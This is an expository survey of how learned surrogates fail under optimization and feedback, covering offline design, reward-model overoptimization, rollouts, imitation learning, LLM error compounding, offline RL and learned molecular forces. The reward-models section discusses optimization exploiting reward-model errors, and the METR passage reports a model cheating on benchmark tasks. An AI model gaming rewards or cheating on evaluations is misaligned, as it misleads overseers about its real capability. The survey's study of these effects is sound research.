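Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, object that this penalty covers only the region the first few steps reach. Their alternative, IGNITE, penalizes sharpness, which is how much a slight change in the network's weights can change its average prediction. They reason that if some small change in the weights would turn the surrogate into the true function, and no small change alters the predictions much, the surrogate must already be close to the true function.

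This sharpness is measured with respect to the weights, not the input, so a low value does not guarantee accurate input gradients. When added to 11 existing methods on four tasks, IGNITE improved the score in 35 of 44 cases, by about 0.02 on average, and lowered it in four. Many of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. On the Ant task, it raised the score of plain gradient ascent from 0.303 to 0.320, still well below the score of the best design in the data.

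### Whether ranking matters more than accuracy

An optimizer only has to find the best design, so it doesn't need accurate scores if the surrogate ranks designs correctly. Tan and colleagues tested this idea with 40 surrogates, five types with eight random starts each. They measured each surrogate's squared error on good designs held out of the training data, and compared it with the quality of the designs that a search on that surrogate produced.

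A surrogate's error had almost no relationship to the quality of the designs it produced. The rank correlation ranged from 0.24 on D'Kitty to −0.57 on the 10-letter DNA task, where surrogates with smaller errors tended to produce worse designs. A measure of ranking correlated better with design quality. It is the share of the true top $k$ designs that are also in the surrogate's top $k$, averaged over all values of $k$. But its correlation with final quality still averaged only about 0.26, and was slightly negative on one task.

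In the ideal case, correct ranking and correct gradients go together. If the surrogate is an increasing function $h$ of the true score $f$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \hat f = h'(f)\,\nabla f$$

so wherever $h'$ is positive the surrogate's gradient points in exactly the right direction and only its length can be wrong. An approximately correct ranking offers no such guarantee. A fine ripple can leave the order of distant designs intact and still reverse the slope between close ones. Lyu and colleagues concede that a search can fail because of unstable gradients even with a correct global ranking.

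Tan and colleagues then trained surrogates with ranking losses, which penalize putting designs in the wrong order instead of predicting the wrong scores. Their method had the best average rank of the 22 methods compared, but the loss explains only part of that result. Adding a ranking loss to plain gradient ascent, with no other changes, raised the Ant score from 0.273 to 0.280, while the complete method scored 0.949. The complete method also trains on thousands of random lists of designs and rescales the surrogate's output before the search, which changes the length of the steps.

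The 2026 paper by Lyu and colleagues gives a theoretical argument for ranking over regression. If good designs beat poor ones by at least $\gamma$, a regression model can put a pair in the wrong order only when at least one of its two predictions is off by at least $\gamma/2$. When $\gamma$ is small, even minor errors can reverse the order, so the guarantee for regression is weak. The guarantee for ranking does not depend on $\gamma$. These guarantees are upper bounds on error, so comparing them doesn't prove that ranking always produces better designs.

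Their method trains mainly on pairs of designs, one from the top 20% of the data and one from the rest. It had the best average rank of seven recent methods, though its lead over the earlier ranking method was mostly within the variation between runs. In a test on a two-dimensional function with three peaks, they trained only on the worst 60% of the designs. The regression surrogate flattened the landscape and missed one peak, while theirs recovered all three.

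Ranking still requires extrapolation. The error in their bound grows with the distance between the best designs and the training data, and their experiments showed the same trend. They conclude that when the best designs are far enough from the training data, no offline method can avoid overestimates.

### Plain gradient ascent on DNA

Plain gradient ascent sometimes works well. In *Regulatory DNA Sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) studied promoters and enhancers, short stretches of DNA that control how active a gene is. For their offline tests, they trained a surrogate on half of the measured sequences, without the top 5%. They report that following its gradient gave surprisingly good results, although earlier work had led them to expect adversarial examples, sequences with high predictions but poor performance. They regard the general question as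 open.

A second network trained on the complete dataset scored the sequences, which were not tested in the laboratory. Networks trained on overlapping data can make the same mistakes, so part of the success may not be real. But Design-Bench reports a similar success. On its 8-letter DNA task, plain gradient ascent scored 0.969, while the best training sequence scored only 0.439.

DNA may be an easier case. Each position holds one of four letters, so a finished design cannot be ten times larger than anything in the data, as a robot's leg could. Good sequences may also be new combinations of familiar parts. Yang and colleagues found that a model given only the number of known protein-binding sites in a sequence predicted its activity with a correlation of about 0.65. If the effects of such parts roughly add up, the surrogate has to learn a nearly linear function, the kind that networks extrapolate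 best.

### Surrogates in numerical optimization

In classical numerical optimization, the software can evaluate the true function during the search, but each evaluation may take a lot of computation. A surrogate trained on earlier evaluations could supply the gradient without the extra evaluations that finite differences need. Giovannelli, Sohab and Vicente (2023), in *The limitation of neural nets for approximation and optimization*, tested this on two sets of standard problems, one of 38 and one of 53, with up to 60 inputs.

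The first comparison was between networks and older surrogates, such as quadratic formulas fitted to the same points. Networks with rectified linear units or smooth variants gave competitive values and gradients but took much longer to train. S-shaped units often gave gradients close to zero. The networks' second derivatives, which describe curvature, were mostly poor.

Giovannelli and colleagues then put the surrogates into an optimizer that uses BFGS, a quasi-Newton method. BFGS chooses each step using the gradient and an estimate of the curvature, which it gets from how the gradient changes between steps. No surrogate, whether a network or an older type, significantly improved on finite differences. On the larger problems, networks tended to be more efficient when the goal was 99% of the best known reduction in the function, but they solved fewer problems. When the goal was 99.999%, they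 performed much worse. Because the optimizer accepted a step only if the true function had fallen enough, bad gradients wasted evaluations but could not cause a failure like the one at $x = 3$.

The BFGS formulas suggest why precise solutions are so hard. With one input, the method estimates curvature by dividing the change in the gradient by the change in the input:

$$\text{curvature} \approx \frac{g_k - g_{k-1}}{x_k - x_{k-1}}$$

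BFGS estimates curvature by dividing the change in the gradient over a step by the step's length. If each gradient can be wrong by 0.05, the change can be wrong by 0.1. Suppose a function's true curvature is 2. After a step of length 1, the estimate lies between 1.9 and 2.1. After a step of length 0.01, the true change in the gradient is only 0.02, and the estimate can be anything from −8 to 12. BFGS ignores negative estimates but uses positive ones. An estimate of 12 makes the next step six times too short, and an estimate of 0.1 makes it twenty times too long. Steps normally shrink as a search approaches the optimum, so the curvature estimates get worse as precision becomes more important.

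A constant error in the gradient would cancel out of this formula, but it would still move the point where the search stops. With a curvature of 2 and a constant error of 0.05, the computed gradient reaches zero 0.025 away from the true optimum. The optimizer of Giovannelli and colleagues had another source of error because it retrained the network at every iteration. This meant that $g_k$ and $g_{k-1}$ came from different networks, and part of their difference came from the retraining instead of the function.

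Surrogates are more useful when finite differences take too much computation. Momeni and colleagues optimized simulated systems that provide no derivatives. The simulator calculated every output and the surrogate supplied only the Jacobian, so any shortfall must come from the gradient. On a network of coupled oscillators, where lower scores are better, 200 iterations with exact gradients reached 0.048. An ordinary surrogate reached 0.131, and one trained on differences between neighbouring points reached 0.081, closing about 60% of the gap. In the design of an amplifier circuit, where higher scores are better, training on these differences raised the score from 8.9 to 9.6, compared with 7.6 for random search.

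### Reward models

Companies that train chatbots have no formula for a good answer, so they train a reward model, a network that scores answers. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the scores $r_a$ and $r_b$ so that the probability of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. Reward models therefore already learn from rankings, and optimizing against them still goes wrong.

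In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimized against a learned reward model. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized a language model against each of these, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

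They described the curves in terms of a distance $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and for reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

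with different fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in each case. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger reward models and more comparison data made the decline less severe. Penalizing the distance from the original model slowed the optimization down but did not raise the gold score at a given distance.

Neither method differentiates the reward model with respect to the answer. Text consists of separate units that cannot change by a tiny amount, so the derivative has no direct use. Best-of-$n$ sampling needs only the scores. Reinforcement learning typically uses the identity

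$$\nabla_w\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r(y)\,\nabla_w \log p_w(y)\,\bigr]$$

where $p_w(y)$ is the probability that a language model with weights $w$ produces answer $y$. The right-hand side contains the value of the reward but not its slope. Over-optimization in language models is therefore mainly a result of wrong values, and a reward model with a noisy input gradient could still be a good one for this purpose.

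Picking the highest-scoring answer can exploit errors in a learned objective even without gradients. If each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 100 answers will score about 3.5 above average, half from quality and half from error. Sampling more answers still improves quality in this case. But if very large errors are more common than very high quality, the top scores come mostly from error, and with more sampling the average quality of the top-scoring answers falls back toward that of an unselected answer. It falls below that level only if the errors favour worse-than-average answers, such as long, confident ones that are false.

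In one run of the DNA study, for example, the surrogate's score for the best sequences kept rising and jumped at around iteration 80, while the second network's score spiked briefly and then declined. The methods in that part of the study used the surrogate's values but not its gradient.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) proved that best-of-$n$ sampling with an imperfect reward model can get worse when $n$ is too large. It also proposed a more cautious selection rule whose guarantee does not weaken as $n$ grows.

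Image generators can be trained with a reward model's gradient or with its values alone, because pixel brightness can change gradually. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, carried the reward model's input gradient back through the steps that produce an image. This is efficient, but it exposes training to errors in the reward's slopes as well as its values, and prolonged training made the images increasingly alike. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used reinforcement learning, which needs only the reward's values. Image quality or variety also declined when they did not penalize distance from the original generator. With the penalty, the generator reached similar rewards and largely kept both, but training took longer.

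## How errors grow when a model's output is fed back to it

In a rollout, each prediction becomes the next input, so an error at one step carries over to the next. The network may shrink or enlarge that error, and it also adds a new one. If the accumulated error moves the inputs away from the training data, the new errors usually get larger.

### The basic recursion

Suppose a system moves from state $x_t$ to $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$, and a network $g$ approximates $f$. The rollout starts from the true state and computes $\hat x_{t+1} = g(\hat x_t)$. Let $e_t$ be the distance between $\hat x_t$ and $x_t$. One step later,

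$$e_{t+1} = \lVert g(\hat x_t) - f(x_t)\rVert \ \le\ \lVert g(\hat x_t) - g(x_t)\rVert + \lVert g(x_t) - f(x_t)\rVert$$

The first term on the right is the old error after it has passed through the network. It is at most $L e_t$, where $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The second term is the new error. If that never exceeds $\varepsilon$, then $e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \varepsilon$. Since the error starts at zero, after $T$ steps

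$$e_T \ \le\ \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$ steps, the limit is about 138 for $L = 1.1$, $T\varepsilon = 0.1$ for $L = 1$, and less than 0.01 for $L = 0.9$.

When $L$ is above 1, a more accurate network extends the usable rollout only a little. Suppose a user can tolerate an error of 1. With $L = 1.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limit on the error passes 1 at step 49. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to $0.0001$ delays this to step 73. With $L = 1$, the same improvement would extend the rollout from 1,000 steps to 10,000.

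Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this bound that also covers random systems. They point out that the inequality can also be split so that the true system's Lipschitz constant replaces the network's, so the smaller of the two constants applies. The bound is tight for a deterministic linear system.

The second version of the bound shows that a rollout can tolerate slope errors that would mislead an optimizer. Suppose a network approximates a system with a slope of 0.5, but adds the earlier ripple, $0.01\sin(200x)$. The ripple makes the network steep enough that the first version of the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. But the true system halves the difference between any two states at each step, and the network adds an error of at most 0.01, so the rollout's error stays below 0.02.

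Neither version lets an engineer predict a rollout's error from test error. In the first, $\varepsilon$ is the error at true states, which can be measured on test data, but $L$ depends on how the network behaves between the true states and the predicted ones. In the second, $L$ is a property of the true system, but $\varepsilon$ is the error at states the network has predicted. Asadi and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ bounds the error at every possible state, a condition that a network trained on limited data rarely meets.

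*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that chaotic systems and robots that handle objects normally stretch differences, with a constant above 1. It proposes training a network to predict the state many steps ahead in a single call, given the whole sequence of planned actions. Such a network never receives its own output, so its errors cannot compound, but it has to learn a more complicated function. According to the paper, only experiments can show whether direct prediction is better for systems that shrink differences.

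### When the one-step error grows too

The formula treats $\varepsilon$ as a constant. Suppose instead that the one-step error is 0.001 on the true path and rises with the square of the distance from it, as happened when a network continued $x^2$ in a straight line. For a system that shrinks differences by 10% per step, the worst case is

$$e_{t+1} = 0.9\,e_t + 0.001 + c\,e_t^2$$

where $c$ measures how quickly the network loses accuracy away from the data. With $c = 2$, the error settles at about 0.014 and stays there. With $c = 3$, it remains below 0.03 for nearly 100 steps, which looks just as stable, and then passes 1 within the next 30. A trial of 80 steps would have given little warning. With $c = 2$ the rollout isn't completely safe either, because a single disturbance that pushed the error above 0.036 would start the same runaway growth.

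A test of a network meant for rollouts therefore has to include rollouts of realistic length. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) describes the usual procedure, which is to run the model on its own predictions and record the error at every step. Short rollouts can also miss failures, because simulations of molecules and the climate can run well for a long time and then fail suddenly.

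### Learning from an expert's demonstrations

In behavior cloning, a robot learns a task by imitating an expert. The expert performs the task, and a network, called a policy, learns to predict the expert's action from the robot's sensor readings. The policy doesn't predict the next state, but its actions determine that state, so its errors still affect its later inputs.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses how the errors compound. Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. Its first mistake may take it to a state that no demonstration covers, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. Because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and can lead to as many as $T$ mistakes in total, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as $T^2\varepsilon$. It would be $T\varepsilon$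 if mistakes had no effect on later states.

This quadratic growth can really occur. One example, due to Kääriäinen, concerns a model that predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. Suppose every item is a yes or a no and should equal the previous one, and the model copies it correctly except with probability $\varepsilon$. After one slip, it faithfully copies the wrong answer until a second slip puts it right. The chance of being wrong at step $t$ is

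$$\frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^t}{2}$$

A model with an error rate of 0.1% would make about one mistake in 1,000 items when tested on correct inputs, but about 284 when run on its own outputs.

A year's worth of extra demonstrations may not help if the expert never gets into trouble. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, that collects the missing examples:

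1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a policy on the recording.
2. Let the policy perform the task, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

In theory, after enough rounds this reduces the extra cost from $T^2\varepsilon$ to about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error on the states that the learned policies visit and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $u$ is small when the expert can recover within a few steps, but if one mistake ruins every later step, $u$ is close to $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before.

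Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. The policy was a simple linear formula that steered from a small image of the screen. When it learned only from a person's laps, more laps did not improve its driving, because they were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of data, the kart no longer fell off.

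In *Super Mario Bros.*, the policy trained only on demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger added those situations to the training data, and the policy learned to get free.

Feedback matters less when the model's output is only a small part of its next input. In a third test, a model read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous prediction as a clue. It recognized 83.6% of letters with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger. Most of the input was the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes could not change.

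### Continuous actions

The quadratic bound counts mistakes, which makes sense for discrete actions such as button presses. A steering angle is never exactly right, so by this count the policy is wrong at every step and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, even if the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

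Their proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The state consists of two numbers, and the first is zero in the data that describe this part of the task. The demonstrations therefore show how the expert responds to the second number but contain no information about the response to the first. Let $a$ be the slope of the policy's response to the first number. With one choice of constants, a policy that copies the expert's response to the second number multiplies any error in the first by

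$$1.4 + a \quad \text{in one system, and} \quad a - 0.9 \quad \text{in the other.}$$

The expert for the first system uses $a = -1.4$ and the expert for the second uses $a = 0.9$. Each removes an error in a single step. The learner can't distinguish the two systems, and the best compromise is $a = -0.25$, which makes an error grow by 15% per step in either one. After 50 steps the error is over a thousand times larger. A policy that does nothing would be safe, since both systems are stable when left alone, but it would fail to imitate the expert.

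This is the problem of a direction in which the training data never vary, with a loop that multiplies the consequences.

In the general theorem, the error after $H$ steps is at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. The theorem applies to smooth policies that look only at the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. If the system is unstable without the expert, the factor is $2^H$, and no method that learns only from the demonstrations can avoid this growth. Both results describe worst cases constructed to be difficult. In a simulation of the stable case, a cloned policy's performance got worse during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell, and purely random actions did better than every learned policy.

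More varied demonstrations can prevent this growth. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that behavior cloning works if the expert's states are spread out enough in all directions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) showed that adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording some of the demonstrations is enough. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the data include the expert's corrections. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require the expert to label the states the policy reaches. On a simulated running robot, sufficiently strong noise did about as well as methods that collect data in several rounds.

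The other common remedy is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions from one observation and the robot carries them out before the next observation. Zhang and colleagues proved that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable on its own, because the effect of an error fades before the policy next reacts to it. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) describes a test for this condition. The test disturbs one recorded action by about the policy's typical error, replays the remaining actions unchanged, and measures how the disturbance develops.

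In practice, chunking seems to help for several reasons. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared it with a delayed policy, which computes a new action at every step but from an observation several steps old. On 90 simulated tasks, an ordinary policy succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunking 89.2% and the delayed policy 94.0%. Older observations help because earlier states have accumulated less error, so they are closer to the training data. People also often act with a delay or pause in the middle of a task, and a policy that sees only the present cannot copy this.

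Delay alone did not always match chunking. In a task that required assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, the ordinary policy succeeded 28.0% of the time, the policy with a delay 51.6% and the chunked policy 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to an averaging effect, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different delays. Choosing the delay at random at each step, which uses all of these predictions, raised the success rate to 71.8%.

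In their theory, the worst-case error of an ordinary policy on a task of $H$ steps can grow like $2^H$, while chunks or delays of $k$ steps limit the growth to about $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For 100 steps and $k = 10$, that reduces the factor from $10^{30}$ to $3 \times 10^{10}$. Both numbers are far too large to predict how a real robot will perform, but the policy with the smaller factor also did better in the experiments.

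Adding noise during data collection may not remove the need for chunks. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that it improved some policies but did not clearly let them work with shorter chunks. The experiment was confounded, because the scripted expert relied on more than the current state and the noise may have made the expert's intentions harder to infer.

### Long chains in language models

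Language models face the same feedback, because each token (a fragment of text) they write becomes part of their input. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued since 2023 that such models are "doomed" because their errors compound, and he repeated the claim at a New York University seminar in September 2025. If each token is wrong with probability $e$, an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives the usual example, in which a 1% error rate leaves a 100-token answer correct only 37% of the time.

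When a language model generates text, the chosen tokens are fed back as input without computing any gradients. As in other rollouts, mistakes that are fed back may lead the model to inputs unlike its training data.

The arithmetic is correct, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) points out that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and a model that never recovers from an error. The last assumption is the easiest to dispute. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

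The error rate isn't constant either. *Beyond Exponential Decay* suggests that only a few key tokens in a text determine whether it is coherent. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 such tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and mistakes elsewhere are negligible, the answer is correct 82% of the time. Applying the 1% rate to every token would give 0.004%.

Even if all three assumptions held, the conclusion would depend on how small the error rate is. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps $H$ that a model can complete with probability $s$ when each step succeeds with probability $p$:

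$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For an even chance of success, $p = 0.99$ allows 69 steps and $p = 0.999$ allows 693, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the possible task ten times longer. In this formula errors are rare, but a single one makes the task fail. In the recursion with $L = 1.1$, every small error grows, so the same improvement added only 24 steps.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of them in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

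Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying forward a wrong total could not alone explain the decline. To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the history that the model saw, inserting wrong answers at a chosen rate. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. A model trained to produce plausible continuations of a text seems to treat its earlier mistakes as a pattern to continue, and using larger models did not fix this.

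*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) expresses the idea in a simple formula. If the error rate is $\bar q$ on a correct history, and past errors raise it in proportion to a constant $c$, then at step $t$ it is approximately

$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1 + c)^{t-1}$$

With $\bar q = 0.001$ and $c = 0.05$, the error rate would be 12.5% by step 100. The formula is presented in the paper as an intuition, and its constants have not been fitted to any model.

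Earlier errors did not affect thinking models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without this training, removing old turns from the history helped, but that works only when the task does not depend on those turns. Asking a model to check its earlier totals gave mixed results because the checks contained mistakes and used up the context window.

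Models may also be worse at finding their own errors than those of others. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably fix an error attributed to someone else but miss the same error in their own output. Inserting the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were largely able to correct the error already.

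Thinking also allowed much longer chains in a single answer. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. Among the thinking models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 completed 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy. The task is artificial because the model doesn't have to plan or choose actions. Sinha and colleagues also examined records of failed runs by agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled this effect, though they call such judgements subjective.

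Models now complete much longer real tasks than the "doomed" argument would suggest. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports a rise from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If a task takes an agent 100,000 tokens, an even chance of success requires no more than about one fatal error per 144,000 tokens. Either such errors are that rare, or agents repair most of them. Agents that write software can run it and see what fails, which gives them information from outside the loop.

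The newest models are becoming hard to measure with existing tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five take 16 hours or more. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were excluded, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

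### Values that train on other values

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Many methods train a network $Q(s, a)$ to estimate the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. The training target comes from the Bellman equation, with the network's own estimate for the next state:

$$Q(s, a) \ \leftarrow\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount. The maximum covers every action available in the next state, including actions that nobody has ever tried there.

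Suppose a robot never receives any reward, so every action is worth exactly zero. Its motor can be set anywhere from 0 to 2, but the recorded data contains only setting 1. The network estimates the value of setting $a$ as $wa$, with $w$ starting at 0.01. The highest estimate in the next state is $2w$, for the untried setting 2. With a discount of 0.99, the target for the recorded setting is $1.98w$. Each round of training therefore multiplies $w$ by 1.98, which is the error recursion with $L = 1.98$, and after ten rounds $w$ is about 9.3.

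If $w$ had started at −0.01, the highest estimate would have been zero, at setting 0, and the first round would have corrected the error completely. Taking the maximum discards underestimates, so only overestimates carry into the next round. If the maximum had covered only the recorded setting, the target would have been $0.99w$, and even an overestimate would have slowly disappeared.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this extrapolation error and demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained a standard learning program on three fixed sets of recorded experience:

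- a million steps by a program that was still learning, with a lot of random variation in its actions
- the experience of a second program that was learning at the same time, by the same method
- a million steps by an expert.

In all three cases the program did much worse than the one that had collected the data. The second is the most striking, because both programs used the same method and learned from identical data, and the only important difference was that one of them chose the actions. When that program overestimated an action, it tried the action, got a poor result and corrected the estimate. The other program could not try actions, so its overestimates remained. With the expert's data, its estimates diverged rapidly and it failed to learn the task.

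Hopper's actions are continuous, so the program could not compare them all. Instead, it trained a second network to choose actions by following an input gradient, the derivative of $Q$ with respect to the action. As in offline design, this means optimizing a learned objective, but here the inflated scores that the optimizer finds also become training targets. Programs that choose from a short list of actions can compare the estimates directly, and they can still spread overestimates without using an input gradient.

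Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy called batch-constrained Q-learning. A generative network generates actions similar to those recorded in similar states, another network may adjust them slightly, and the program picks the one with the highest estimated value. The program also trains two value networks and relies on the lower estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, for systems with finitely many states and no randomness, an idealized version does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, from any starting state in the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that a version for discrete actions outperformed the earlier methods on a set of Atari games, and that the best methods had stable value estimates.

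Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the value estimates instead of restricting which actions the program can choose. It adds a penalty that lowers the estimated values of actions the program would otherwise choose and raises those of recorded actions. The program then chooses an untried action only if it looks much better than the recorded ones. As with conservative models in offline design, the program may miss an untried action that is better.

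A program can also learn a world model and plan inside it, replacing the chain of value estimates with a rollout. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the more a program plans inside a flawed model, the more it may exploit the model's errors. Many practical methods therefore keep rollouts short, or compare several models to detect when a plan has left the training data.

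## Simulations driven by learned forces and learned physics

A molecular simulation with a learned model follows the network's input gradient, as an optimizer does, and feeds the result back into the network, as a rollout does. It is therefore exposed to false low values, wrong slopes and compounding errors. Climate models with a learned component have a similar loop, but a conventional fluid solver calculates part of each step.

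### How a learned force moves atoms

Chemists simulate a molecule by calculating the force on every atom, moving all the atoms a tiny distance, and repeating. Density functional theory gives accurate forces but is slow. For a cluster of 149 atoms, *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (2026) reports about 20 seconds per step with density functional theory and 0.006 to 0.065 seconds with learned models. A million steps would take about 230 days with density functional theory and less than one day with a learned model.

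Most learned models work as follows:

1. The network predicts the energy $E$ from the positions and chemical elements of the atoms.
2. Automatic differentiation gives the force on each atom, which is the negative of the input gradient, $F = -\partial E/\partial x$.
3. Newton's second law turns the forces into new positions a short time later.
4. The new positions become the network's next input.

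A standard formula for the third step is

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t - x_{t-1} + \frac{(\Delta t)^2}{m}\,F(x_t)$$

where $m$ is the atom's mass and $\Delta t$ is the time step, usually about one femtosecond, or a millionth of a nanosecond.

Developers normally train these networks on forces as well as energies. A molecule of aspirin has 21 atoms, so each example supplies one energy and the 63 components of its gradient. Most of the surrogates in earlier sections were trained without gradient data. Training on forces often makes the learned forces very accurate on held-out examples, and the failures come from arrangements of atoms that the training data do not cover.

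Some networks predict forces directly instead of deriving them from a predicted energy, which is faster because it needs no backward pass. But such forces may not be the gradient of any energy, so atoms can travel around a closed path and return with more energy than they started with. *The dark side of the forces* (2024) measured this effect in water simulations that should have conserved energy. One direct-force model heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a thousandth of a nanosecond), and a general-purpose model called ORB heated it ten times faster. Deriving the forces from a predicted energy prevents this heating, but the simulation then conserves that energy even if the prediction is wrong.

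### Holes in the energy surface

At a constant temperature $T$, a simulation visits each arrangement of atoms with a probability proportional to $e^{-E/k_BT}$, where $E$ is the arrangement's energy and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose that breaking a certain bond takes 4 electronvolts. At 500 kelvin, $k_BT$ is about 0.043 electronvolts, so the broken state is about $10^{40}$ times less likely than the intact one, and the simulation should never reach it. If the training data don't cover the broken state and the network predicts 0.2 electronvolts instead, the broken state is only about a hundred times less likely, and a simulation of a million steps will probably reach it.

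Chemists call a region of falsely low energy a hole. A region of falsely high energy does less harm because the atoms stay away from it, just as an optimizer avoids designs that its surrogate scores too low.

*Teachers that teach the irrelevant* (Yuan and Head-Gordon, 2025) shows two ways a simulation of aspirin fails. In one, a hydrogen atom drifts away from its carbon atom, and the network predicts no force to pull it back. In the other, the angle between two hydrogen atoms on the same carbon shrinks until they collide, and a huge force then throws them apart.

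A huge force can break a molecule in a single time step. By the formula for the next position, a force of 1 electronvolt per ångström shifts a hydrogen atom by about 0.01 ångströms in a one-femtosecond step. A force 100 times larger shifts it by almost 1 ångström, about the length of its bond to an oxygen atom in water. The next input is then a broken molecule, which is even less like the training data.

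### Force error as a guide to stability

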